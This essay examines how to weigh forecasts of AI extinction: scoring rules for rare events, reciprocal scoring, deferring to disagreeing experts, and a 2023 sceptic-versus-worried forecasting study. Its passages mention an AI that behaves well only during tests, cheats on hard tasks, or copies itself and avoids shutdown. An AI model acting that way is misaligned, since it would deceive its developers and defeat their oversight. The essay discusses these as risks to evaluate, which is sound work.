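Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always states it. The second does the same, except that he never goes below 1%, so he says 1% even when the true chance is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor find that each forecaster must answer on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before there is a 95% chance that the first has the better score.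 They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

We can check the first figure. Fay and Gus give different answers only when the true probability is below 1%, which is one question in a hundred. On those questions, Fay's logarithmic score is better by 0.0025 on average, so over all questions she is ahead by only 0.000025 per question. Luck matters far more. Each forecaster's score on a single question has a variance of 0.25, so if they answer different questions, the difference between them has a variance of 0.5. For a 95% chance that Fay comes out ahead, her expected lead has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores. The number of questions each must answer is therefore:

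1.645² × 0.5 / 0.000025² = about 2 billion

Narayanan and Kapoor get a hundred million because the rough calculation in their footnote leaves out constants such as the 1.645. On their own assumptions, the number needed to catch Gus is higher.

But the calculation assumes that Fay and Gus answer *different* questions. Almost all the luck then comes from questions on which they would have agreed, because one of them may happen to get more surprising elections and score worse. If they answer the same questions, a surprising election hurts both scores equally, so only the questions below 1% affect the gap between them.

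On those, Fay gains about 0.005 whenever the event doesn't happen, because she gave it a lower chance than Gus did. She loses about 0.5 when it does happen. Over 1,400 such questions, about 7 of the events should happen, so she gains about 7 points and loses about 3.5. The number of events that happen will vary, but she has about a 95% chance of finishing ahead. If only one question in a hundred is of this kind, 1,400 of them means a list of 140,000. The same reasoning works for the Brier score:

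| What Fay and Gus answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | 2 billion each | 2 trillion each |
| The same questions, all probabilities | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| The same questions, all below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

So an organiser could catch Gus exaggerating with about a thousand well-chosen questions, or fewer if he exaggerated more. If he gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance was one in a million, he would expect three to happen. If his forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none did.

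Getting people to answer a thousand questions about rare events would still be hard. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions of all kinds, and only 38 have answers. But AI forecasters can answer thousands of questions cheaply, and their makers can test them on past events by giving them only the information available beforehand. Such tests should show whether a particular system exaggerates the chance of coups, epidemics and dam failures.

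Even if it doesn't, it could still exaggerate the chance that AI will kill everyone, just as someone who forecasts elections well could misjudge the chance of an alien landing. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody's record can show that their estimate of extinction is reliable. But forecasts of rare events in general can be tested. The estimate of extinction can't be checked this way because extinction from AI is so unlike the events used to test forecasters.

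They also argue that scoring rules push forecasters towards high probabilities. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. They infer that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of her range, but this goes too far. If she thinks the chance of some disaster is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, her best answer is the average, 5.05%, as their own footnote implies. Reporting 10% would lower her expected score.

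The average, 5.05%, is her credence, so it isn't biased towards alarm even though it is much closer to 10% than to 0.1%. If she faced a hundred independent disasters of this sort and was equally unsure about each, she should expect about five to happen.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to reward the forecaster, so the tournament's organisers also used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting each other's forecasts.

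Forecasters can be paid for predicting what a group of careful strangers, whom they can't talk to, will say about a question. A forecaster might expect the strangers to study the evidence and end up somewhere near the truth, so the best strategy is to do the same. If everyone reasons like this, they all have an incentive to work hard and report what they find, and the organisers can pay them the same week. Researchers have tried the method on questions that also allowed ordinary scoring, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and the forecasts were about as good as those made under ordinary scoring.

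Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the argument holds only if extra work brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Both conditions are plausible for Covid policies, since there were figures on infections and deaths to study. But with extinction from AI, extra work may not bring anyone closer to the truth. And now that the tournament's medians are public, a forecaster who wants to match a group of AI experts can simply start from 3% and adjust it slightly. Later estimates might then cluster more tightly around 3% without anyone having learned anything.

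Reciprocal scoring also can't reveal an error that the whole group shares. Suppose all but one of the people in a village set their clocks by a church tower that is ten minutes slow, and the council gives a prize for the clock closest to the average. A clock that is ten minutes slow wins. The villager who set hers by the radio comes last, and the council can't tell from the results that she was right.

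The same could happen with AI, in either direction. If a hundred forecasters all think extinction has a 5% chance, the person who says 5% scores best, even if a better reading of the evidence would have led them to 0.1% or 50%. On questions that have answers, forecasters would eventually score badly for such a mistake under ordinary scoring, as they did when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad.

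In the 2022 tournament, the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This supports the lower numbers only if people who understand other forecasters also tend to understand the risks. The forecasters they predicted well included those who underestimated AI by giving it a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the olympiad, so predicting them accurately doesn't show an understanding of the risks.

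## How much should a non-expert defer to the experts?

People who don't study AI mostly have to rely on people who do. Relying on experts works well on most subjects because the experts broadly agree, but on AI they don't. The writer Richard Hanania discusses a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He asks what a non-expert is supposed to do with such numbers.

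Editors often leave readers to choose between opposing views. In September 2026, the news outlet Zeteo published two essays on consecutive days. Soares argued in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, as he had in his book with Yudkowsky, that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone. The other essay was by Paris Marx, a technology critic who doubts such warnings. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the choice is difficult for readers because some smart people take the claim seriously and others insist that it is "hysterical nonsense".

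### Who counts as an expert?

At least four groups could claim to be the experts. Machine-learning researchers build and train AI systems. AI safety researchers have spent the most time studying how those systems might go wrong. Forecasters have track records of predicting other events, and historians and economists of technology know how earlier inventions spread and how people adapted to them.

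None of these groups is expert in every field the question involves. According to Talking Points Memo, Gary Marcus complains that most people in AI who expect extinction know very little about the fields it would come from. Someone who predicts that AI will design a lethal virus, for example, is making a claim about virology as well as AI. Sceptics can have similar gaps. An economist who knows how slowly factories adopted electric motors may have no idea what the next AI model will be able to do.

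In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student who works on this problem asks whether safety researchers are the right people to trust. People who already fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and the work may bias them further. But many other AI researchers clearly haven't considered the arguments they dismiss. The student couldn't decide which group to trust, and put the chance of a permanent catastrophe if AI reaches human level between 0.1% and 95%.

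The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has a large stock of true beliefs about the main questions in a subject and the skill to answer new ones. In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it, but may still be wrong about the main questions. Nobody has shown that they are an expert in the strong sense on what superintelligent AI would do. Safety researchers and their best-informed critics are experts in the weak sense, so they are good people to ask about the arguments, but we can't assume their conclusions are reliable.

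Some philosophers doubt that expert opinion is worth much on any subject. Moti Mizrahi argues that an expert's saying something doesn't make it significantly more likely to be true. Seidel (2014), in *From Reasonably Scrutinizing Authorities To Scepticism*, replies that many arguments from expert opinion are strong. The value of expert opinion probably varies by subject, and two psychologists have worked out what it depends on.

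### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how often intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters whose intuition was very good. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agree that skilled intuition requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the person must have had a good chance to learn them, with quick and clear feedback.

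Nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, because there are early signs and they have seen many sick babies. Long-term political forecasters don't meet the conditions. The experts Philip Tetlock studied did no better at long-range political forecasts than untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein think such forecasts fail because history is too complicated to predict.

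The same person can be skilled at one task and unskilled at another. For example, weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and auditors who are good at checking accounts may be much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule rather than the exception. AI researchers' expertise seems to be fractionated too:

| What an AI researcher might predict | Is there a regular pattern? | When does she find out? |
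|---|---|---|
| Whether a larger version of a model will do better on a test | Usually | In weeks or months |
| Whether a model will cheat on a task that is too hard for it | To some extent | In days |
| How quickly companies will adopt AI | Only a weak one | In years |
| Whether governments will agree to limit AI | Hardly any | In years or decades |
| Whether superintelligent AI would kill everyone | Nobody knows | Never, if it does |

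Being right about the top rows may make a researcher too confident about the bottom ones. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments but only late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. They also warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right. Flimsy but repetitive evidence can make people very confident, and anyone who has read ten essays making the same case about AI has that kind of evidence.

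Feedback can also mislead. In the early 20th century, a physician often suspected that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which spread the disease, so his suspicions usually proved right. AI developers could have a similar problem. If a model has learned only to behave well during tests, good test results will mislead its developers, and years of such results won't improve their judgment.

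Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, which an expert who can calculate the answer doesn't need. But nobody has a theory of AI that allows such a calculation, so an expert's p(doom) relies heavily on intuition, and neither condition holds for this question. We should therefore give little weight to any one expert's figure, whether it is 90% or one in a million. Non-experts still shouldn't just substitute their own hunches, because their intuition is even less trained.

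### Five things a non-expert can check

Goldman asks how a novice can decide which of two rival experts to trust without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and what other experts think of their ability, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice often can't judge an expert's arguments because she doesn't know whether the technical premises are true. But when two experts disagree, she can notice which one answers the other's objections. If one has a reply to every point and the other keeps ignoring the replies, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Readers can check this in the public letters between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, where Alexander answers Pinker's four arguments in order. Zeteo's pair of essays is less useful if neither writer replies to the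 other. Readers can also judge more of the argument about AI than they could in a field like particle physics. They need an expert to tell them how accurately training instils goals, but they can consider for themselves whether companies would hand over control to a system that made them money.

*Agreement* from other experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they aren't independent. Suppose a reader has a credence of 10% that AI will be hard to control, and thinks an expert is twice as likely to warn about this if it is true than if it is false. One warning raises her credence to 18%. Warnings from five experts who reached their views separately would raise it to 78%. But if four of them just repeat the first, it should stay at 18%. Goldman points out that the same can hold when they don't always repeat him. If they follow him 80% of the time, whether he is right or wrong, their agreement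 still adds nothing.

Experts on AI are probably somewhere between these extremes. If each of the other four has a 60% chance of joining the first expert's warning when it is true and a 50% chance when it is false, support from all four raises the reader's credence from 18% to 32%. Support from four independent experts would raise it much more.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion might add something, for example, if people choose carefully whom to follow, since an expert's having many followers would then be some evidence that she is reliable.

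On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the dangers of AI. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) introduced the letter partly as an answer to people who suspect that the warnings are hype from AI companies. He wrote that mathematicians can see "independently, and very clearly" that the speed of development is very worrying. He seems right about the speed, because mathematicians have watched AI take on their own kind of work. But many of the signatories probably had the same few advances in mind, so we shouldn't treat their views as 42 separate pieces of evidence. Their skill at mathematics also gives them no special insight into whether a powerful AI would turn against people.

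*Credentials* are strong on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for research that led to modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn about superintelligence, while LeCun dismisses the danger. A two-to-one split is very weak evidence, and the award was for work on machine learning, which is only part of the question. Credentials are more useful for ruling out people who know nothing about AI than for choosing between people who know a lot.

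*Interests* can distort even sincere opinions. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. In AI, people on every side have interests. Safety researchers get funding because people take the danger seriously, while other AI researchers might lose funding or freedom if governments restricted their work. A novice can sometimes find experts with less at stake. For example, nobody who had worked with the AI industry could sign the mathematicians' letter, which ruled out Terence Tao even though he supports it. But Goldman points out that a bias shared by a whole field is harder for an outsider to detect, because the experts who might confirm a claim share the bias too.

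Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence. Anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. His example is an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, which most people can't predict now but anyone there that day will be able to see. The same has happened with some claims about AI. In 2022 it took expertise to judge whether an AI system would soon reach gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, and now anyone can look it up. Alexander uses Pinker's track record against him, saying that at every stage since GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker has thought it implausible that AI would get much more intelligent.

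However, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on short-range questions and how much they feared disaster. And people could easily check the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2100 only if it turned out to be false, because otherwise nobody would be left to check it.

### Do the tests fail when people need them most?

The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use tests like Goldman's and that these are the right tests to use. But he argues that applying them properly to a long-running dispute requires the expertise that a novice lacks.

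A well-prepared debater can seem to answer every objection and will usually outshine a real expert who isn't used to debating. Scientists also have good reasons to rely on each other, but only someone who knows a field well can tell when they rely on each other too much. People who deny that humans cause climate change have found supporters with excellent credentials, including a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They also accuse climate scientists of chasing grants and dispute the temperature records.

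Levy compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert in one field who passes judgment on questions in another. Trespassers are usually unreliable, and he sees no reason to expect novices to do better. In his view, people use the tests only to extend the trust they already have. Two readers may both consider an employee's interests when judging the employee's warning, but the one who distrusts technology companies will think it is marketing, and the one who trusts them will think it is a brave confession. So the tests work well for people who already trust the right sources, but they don't help people who don't know whom to trust or who trust the wrong people.

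This is a strong objection to using the tests to pick a winner between rival AI experts, but a weaker one to using them only to form a reasonable credence. A non-expert can do that without deciding whether Hinton or LeCun is right. She can shift her credence a little when she learns that one side's supporters all rely on the same argument.

AI also differs from Levy's main examples, such as climate science, in that experts have no proven skill at predicting its long-run outcome. A layperson who rejects climate science is overruling people whose methods have worked in many cases that others could check. She isn't doing that if she doubts both the experts who expect AI to kill everyone and those who are sure it won't. She would be trespassing, though, if she told machine-learning researchers that their test results were wrong.

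### Authority or adviser?

A novice who has found a good expert still has to decide what to do with the expert's opinion. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey compares two models. If the expert is an *authority*, the novice adopts the expert's view and sets aside her own reasons on the question. If the expert is an *adviser*, she treats the expert's view as evidence and weighs it with everything else she knows.

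The philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski defend the authority model by arguing that it makes people right more often. Zagzebski gives the example of a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, in random order. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on only about three-quarters of the flashes, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Similarly, someone who occasionally overrules a better judge will usually make more mistakes than someone who never does.

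Lackey replies that the authority model can't explain how people should recognise a terrible answer. Suppose your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. Zagzebski says you may stop treating the doctor as an authority. But Lackey points out that you can see the advice is absurd only by weighing it against what else you know, which is what the adviser model recommends. The authority model also offers no good way to choose between two authorities who contradict each other, as Hinton and LeCun do. And a person who later loses faith in the authority she relied on may have no evidence of her own, because she never thought she needed any.

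An adviser should be able to explain her reasons. Lackey describes a cancer specialist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. A reliable colleague told her the diagnosis, but she hasn't seen the test results and can't answer the patient's questions. Even if the diagnosis is right, she shouldn't give it to him on that basis. Many people who repeat a 10% chance of extinction are in a similar position, because they can say whose estimate it is but not what would raise or lower it.

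Lackey thinks a novice who can't tell which adviser is right can still judge them by noticing who explains the subject clearly and listens to objections. But people can also explain mistaken views clearly, and Levy's skilled debaters would do well on this test. Lackey accepts that an adviser must also be reliable, which is no easier for the novice to check.

As Lackey notes, a novice who treats experts as advisers could still regard an expert's opinion as such strong evidence that it always outweighed her own. A non-expert should simply believe machine-learning researchers who say that a new model makes fewer programming errors than the old one, because they have measured it. But she should ask for their reasons if they say that AI will kill everyone, or that it certainly won't.

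### When equals disagree

The experts also have to decide how far to defer to each other. Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if they are equally good at answering it. Lackey uses Adam Elga's definition, in which your peer is someone you think is as likely as you are to be mistaken.

Suppose two friends, both good at arithmetic, work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. David Christensen, who made this example famous, thinks both should become much less confident in their answers, since at least one has made a mistake and neither has any reason to think it was the other. Elga agrees that people should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own. Thomas Kelly disagrees. He thinks that if the first friend added correctly, she may be entitled to keep her answer, because the numbers on the bill support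 $43 and her friend's mistake doesn't change that.

The friends can settle their disagreement with a calculator, but experts on AI can't. If Kelly is right, some of the experts may be entitled to keep their credences because they have understood the evidence correctly. But they all think they have, so his view doesn't help them identify which of them are entitled to do so.

They also probably do not see each other as peers. Elga observes that people who disagree about a controversial subject usually disagree about many related questions too, so each has reasons to think the other less reliable. Someone who fears AI, for example, may also think that sceptics misunderstand how training works and how quickly AI is improving. That might explain why so few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, though an outside observer could not distinguish it from stubbornness.

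Hinton may have moved his estimate towards those of his peers. People usually quote his figure as 10 to 20%, but *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that his "independent personal assessment" is above 50%. The word "independent" suggests that he lowered his figure to allow for people who disagree with him. If so, a non-expert who averages his 10 to 20% with the sceptics' estimates will count the sceptics twice.

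A non-expert isn't a peer of the experts on either side. In the restaurant example, a third friend who had only glanced at the bill should give up her own guess and think the answer is probably $43 or $45.

### Splitting the difference

Suppose one expert gives extinction a 20% chance and another gives it 0.12%, and a reader trusts them equally. The obvious compromise is to average the two, which gives about 10%.

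The reader could also take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, or 0.0012. Their geometric mean is about 0.0173, or odds of roughly 1 to 58, which is a probability of 1.7%. Both methods give the experts equal weight, but one answer is about six times the other.

The methods also respond differently to an extreme opinion. Suppose the second expert changes his mind and says 0.0012%, a hundred times less than before:

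| Method | Second expert says 0.12% | Second expert says 0.0012% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | 0.17% |

The ordinary average barely changes, so one alarmed expert can keep it high whatever the sceptics say. But the geometric mean falls by a factor of ten, so one extreme sceptic can pull it down almost as far as he likes, or make it zero by answering exactly zero.

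The ordinary average makes sense if the reader thinks one of the two experts has the right probability but she has no idea which, like the forecaster who was torn between 10% and 0.1%. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both are estimating the same odds, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

Both methods have technical faults. The ordinary average gives different results depending on whether the reader averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both experts see evidence that is three times as likely if AI will kill everyone as if it won't. The first expert's credence rises to 43% and the second's to 0.36%, which average to 22%. If the reader instead averages first and then updates her 10% on the same evidence, she gets 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 4.9% in either order.

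On the other hand, the geometric mean of the odds can change when someone divides the outcome into parts. Suppose the first expert's 20% consists of 10% for AI acting by itself and 10% for people using AI as a weapon, and the second expert's 0.12% consists of 0.11% and 0.01%. If the reader uses the geometric mean of the odds to get a probability for each part and adds the results, she gets 1.4% rather than 1.7%. Ordinary averages add up to 10% however she divides the outcome.

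She doesn't have to trust the two experts equally, either. If she gives the second expert nine times as much weight as the first, the ordinary average falls to 2.1%. So when a newspaper reports what experts think "on average", someone has already chosen how to weight and average their views, and those choices can matter more than adding another expert.

### Judging the arguments yourself

Yudkowsky and Soares think people should rely less on experts and more on the arguments. The web page for If Anyone Builds It advises readers to look at both sides' arguments and "assess them for yourself", and to treat the reasons experts disagree as an afterthought.

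It also argues that the disagreement among experts is a bad sign. Nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have agreed that global nuclear war could be a catastrophe. When experts disagree so much about how a machine works, their field is immature. That immaturity usually makes people safer, because physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter couldn't have built a bomb. But AI companies can "grow" powerful systems without understanding them. The page compares this to physicists producing ever larger explosions while arguing about how the explosions work.

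This is a good reason not to find the disagreement reassuring, though the page doesn't claim that it proves the book's thesis. The same argument also counts against the book's confidence, because if nobody understands AI well enough to agree about it, neither do the people who are nearly certain that it will kill everyone.

The advice to judge for yourself also has a practical problem. In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a student who studies the arguments for a living admits to changing views depending on what they read last. A reader who finds one side convincing and then the other has learned that she is easy to convince. She should give less weight to how persuasive an argument feels, and be slow to change her view much because of one book.

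The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote in October 2026 that arguments about a subject like AI come in layers. The bottom layer contains the objections that occur to everyone who starts thinking about the subject. Above it are the usual replies, then replies to those, and so on. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat a bottom-layer argument that scientists answered long ago, and he realised that he had been doing the same with AI.

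In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that never came out, probably, Gowers thinks, because he offered little more than bottom-layer arguments. His main one was that AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. The usual reply is that a chess program will defend its king whether or not it wants anything as people do. A sceptic can respond that the program was built to win at chess, and that nothing similar makes a chatbot try to stay in power. People who fear AI then point out that companies now train AI agents to complete long tasks and get past obstacles. The argument is then about what that training produces, which researchers can study.

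Gowers knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and had thought about the question much more than he had, so he decided to look harder at it, but he didn't adopt their view. He had put off reading about the subject, partly because he feared it would leave him with moral duties he didn't want. When he finally read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he finished it within a day and thought it was better than the reviews had suggested. He is still too uncertain to recommend any particular position, but he asks people who dismiss the danger for basic reasons to accept that those reasons already have answers, and that "you need answers to those answers".

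An objection can have a well-known reply and still be right, because the reply may be bad. But someone who hasn't heard the reply can't judge it, so her objection justifies very little confidence. A reader who becomes alarmed after one article, and hasn't looked for the sceptics' answer to it, also has very little justification for confidence.

A non-expert has better reason not to defer if she can name a gap in the argument that the experts haven't filled. The chess analogy for a conflict between people and a superintelligence has such a gap. She can see it without a degree, even if she accepts everything machine-learning researchers say about how quickly AI is improving.

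A non-expert can also reasonably discount experts' confidence because experts get no feedback on the question, as long as she discounts confident sceptics as well. A bias the experts share is another good reason for doubt, but only if she has evidence of it. Talking Points Memo wrote that many critics on the left responded to the September warnings by reflex, saying the companies were just trying to scare people, and that this response fitted too easily with what the critics already believed.

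The student looks for points that one side has conceded to the other. If an expert who thinks the danger is exaggerated still accepts that AI will probably surpass people within decades, a novice can be fairly confident about that step, since denying it would have helped the expert's case. The student had noticed many such concessions from sceptics, and they were a large part of why the top of that very wide range was as high as 95%.

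## Are everyone's beliefs equally justified?

A non-expert who has listened to both sides and still can't tell which is right may conclude that her guess is as good as anyone's. Some well-informed critics of extinction forecasts come close to making the same claim.

### The case for parity

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the main argument that everyone's beliefs about extinction from AI are equally justified. After reading the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that nothing makes forecasters' hunches about extinction "more credible than yours or ours or anyone else's". They accept that training helps people forecast political events. But training teaches people to use evidence well, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there is very little evidence about extinction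 from AI.

In her book *Prophecy* (2026), quoted in The Irish Times, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She cites nine expert forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100.

The argument is that nobody's belief is better justified than anyone else's, because nobody has better evidence or a better method, and that the evidence everyone shares doesn't point clearly to one answer. If it did, well-informed people would mostly agree, but they don't.

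The disagreement shows less than it seems to. Véliz's two figures are for different questions, since the higher one allows an extra century and doesn't require everyone to die. Even on a single question, a wide spread shows only that most of the answers are wrong. If five passengers each name a different next stop for their train, at least four of them are wrong, but the fifth may know the stop from taking the train every day.

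People can also use the same evidence well or badly. Readers two-thirds of the way through a detective novel have all read the same pages, and perhaps none of them can be confident who the murderer is. But a reader who noticed that the gardener lied about his train has a better-supported suspicion than one who accuses the cook out of a dislike of cooks. On the tournament questions that now have answers, members of the public were far less accurate than the participants, although nearly all the relevant information was available to anyone.

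Véliz thinks the superforecasters are "probably closer to an accurate prediction". This is consistent with her scepticism if she means only that every forecast is poor and some are worse than others, but it conflicts with the claim that everyone's beliefs are equally justified. To say that 0.38% is closer than 30.5%, she needs a reason, either about AI or about the people who gave the figures, and that reason would also make one belief better justified than the other.

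Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who takes these estimates seriously should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. They give several reasons for thinking that the estimates are too high. If those reasons are good, they are also good reasons to prefer a lower estimate.

These critics mainly want to deny that a forecaster's hunch gives anyone authority over other people. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with public policy, and Véliz complains that prophets "impose their view of the future on you". They may be right, but this doesn't require everyone's beliefs to be equally justified. A voter who has studied every party's programme and one who likes the colour of a candidate's tie each get one vote, but that doesn't mean they chose equally well.

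### Eight weeks of argument

The argument that everyone's beliefs are equally justified is stronger if people can study the question for weeks, debate it with capable opponents and still disagree widely. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that brought together 22 such people in April and May 2023.

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other eleven were worried about AI, and included AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of this second group. For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts and argued online. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two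 had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median worried participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The 0.001 and 0.25 in Lohn's brief are therefore the starting medians. The worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

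Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned understanding an argument better, and that argument was about how often other species died out after humans arose.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that the groups simply misunderstood each other, because each could summarise most of the other's case. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own case began with the many things that would have to go wrong. As the two lists of six steps showed, someone who thinks only about what must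 go wrong can easily arrive at a much lower probability of disaster.

### Events that might close the gap

The researchers also looked for events that would bring the groups' views closer together by the end of 2030. From about 250 ideas, they chose 33 questions for quick forecasts and a few for longer forecasts. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what their credence in catastrophe would be if it happened.

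One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The researchers calculated how the answer would affect every possible pair of one sceptic and one worried participant. In a typical pair, the sceptic's estimate was 0.2% and the worried participant's was 22.9%. If testers found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 percentage points, because the worried participant would become much more worried while the sceptic would barely change. If testers didn't find them, the gap would narrow to about 19 points. The pair's combined estimate of the chance that testers would find them was 22%, so the researchers expect the gap to shrink by about 5% on average, from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

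So this question explains very little of the disagreement, and no other question about the years to 2030 did much better. Evidence could still change these people's minds a great deal. A consistent person's credence now must equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expected to be more worried next year, she should be more worried already. A sceptic at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise her credence to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if testers found those abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. The researchers also asked about events one at a time, so we don't know how participants would respond to several surprises together.

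The two groups would react differently to some news. The researchers asked participants how their forecasts would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030. The worried participants would become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts at all. One explained that these alignment researchers think very differently from him and hadn't convinced him so far, so he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds, though it would depend on their reasons. It is at least consistent for a sceptic to ignore the alignment researchers both when they are alarmed and when they are reassured.

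### What they still disagreed about

The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They also gave fairly similar chances that AI will do something terrible within a thousand years, such as causing extinction, halving the population or making human life miserable. They differed mainly about when:

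| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.) The median worried participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Many sceptics thought that AI would need robots, that businesses would be slow to adopt it, or that people would choose not to use it widely.

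Besides timing, the sceptics and the worried participants disagreed about how likely an AI is to develop goals that would lead it to kill people, and about how hard it would be to kill everyone. The possibility that a few people would survive wasn't the main reason their forecasts differed. When the researchers asked for the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the median sceptic still said 1% and the median worried participant 32%.

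*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and moral views. The distinction is useful because people who disagree only about a definition may agree about the evidence. In the 2023 study, the dispute was mostly about causes. Both groups expected very capable AI but disagreed about what it would lead to.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict the future.

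One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this last difference is really one of outlook. It is if the worried participants trust long theoretical arguments on most subjects, but if they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, while people who expect no break can point to the historical record. Both may be right. The first reader's question would be easy to test by asking the same people about long arguments that some other new technology will ruin or save the world.

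In other fields, scholars who work with their opponents don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of surveyed participants said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Participants rarely gave up their original theories, but many came away with a more detailed understanding of the problem. So the lack of agreement in the AI study isn't a sign that its subject is uniquely hopeless.

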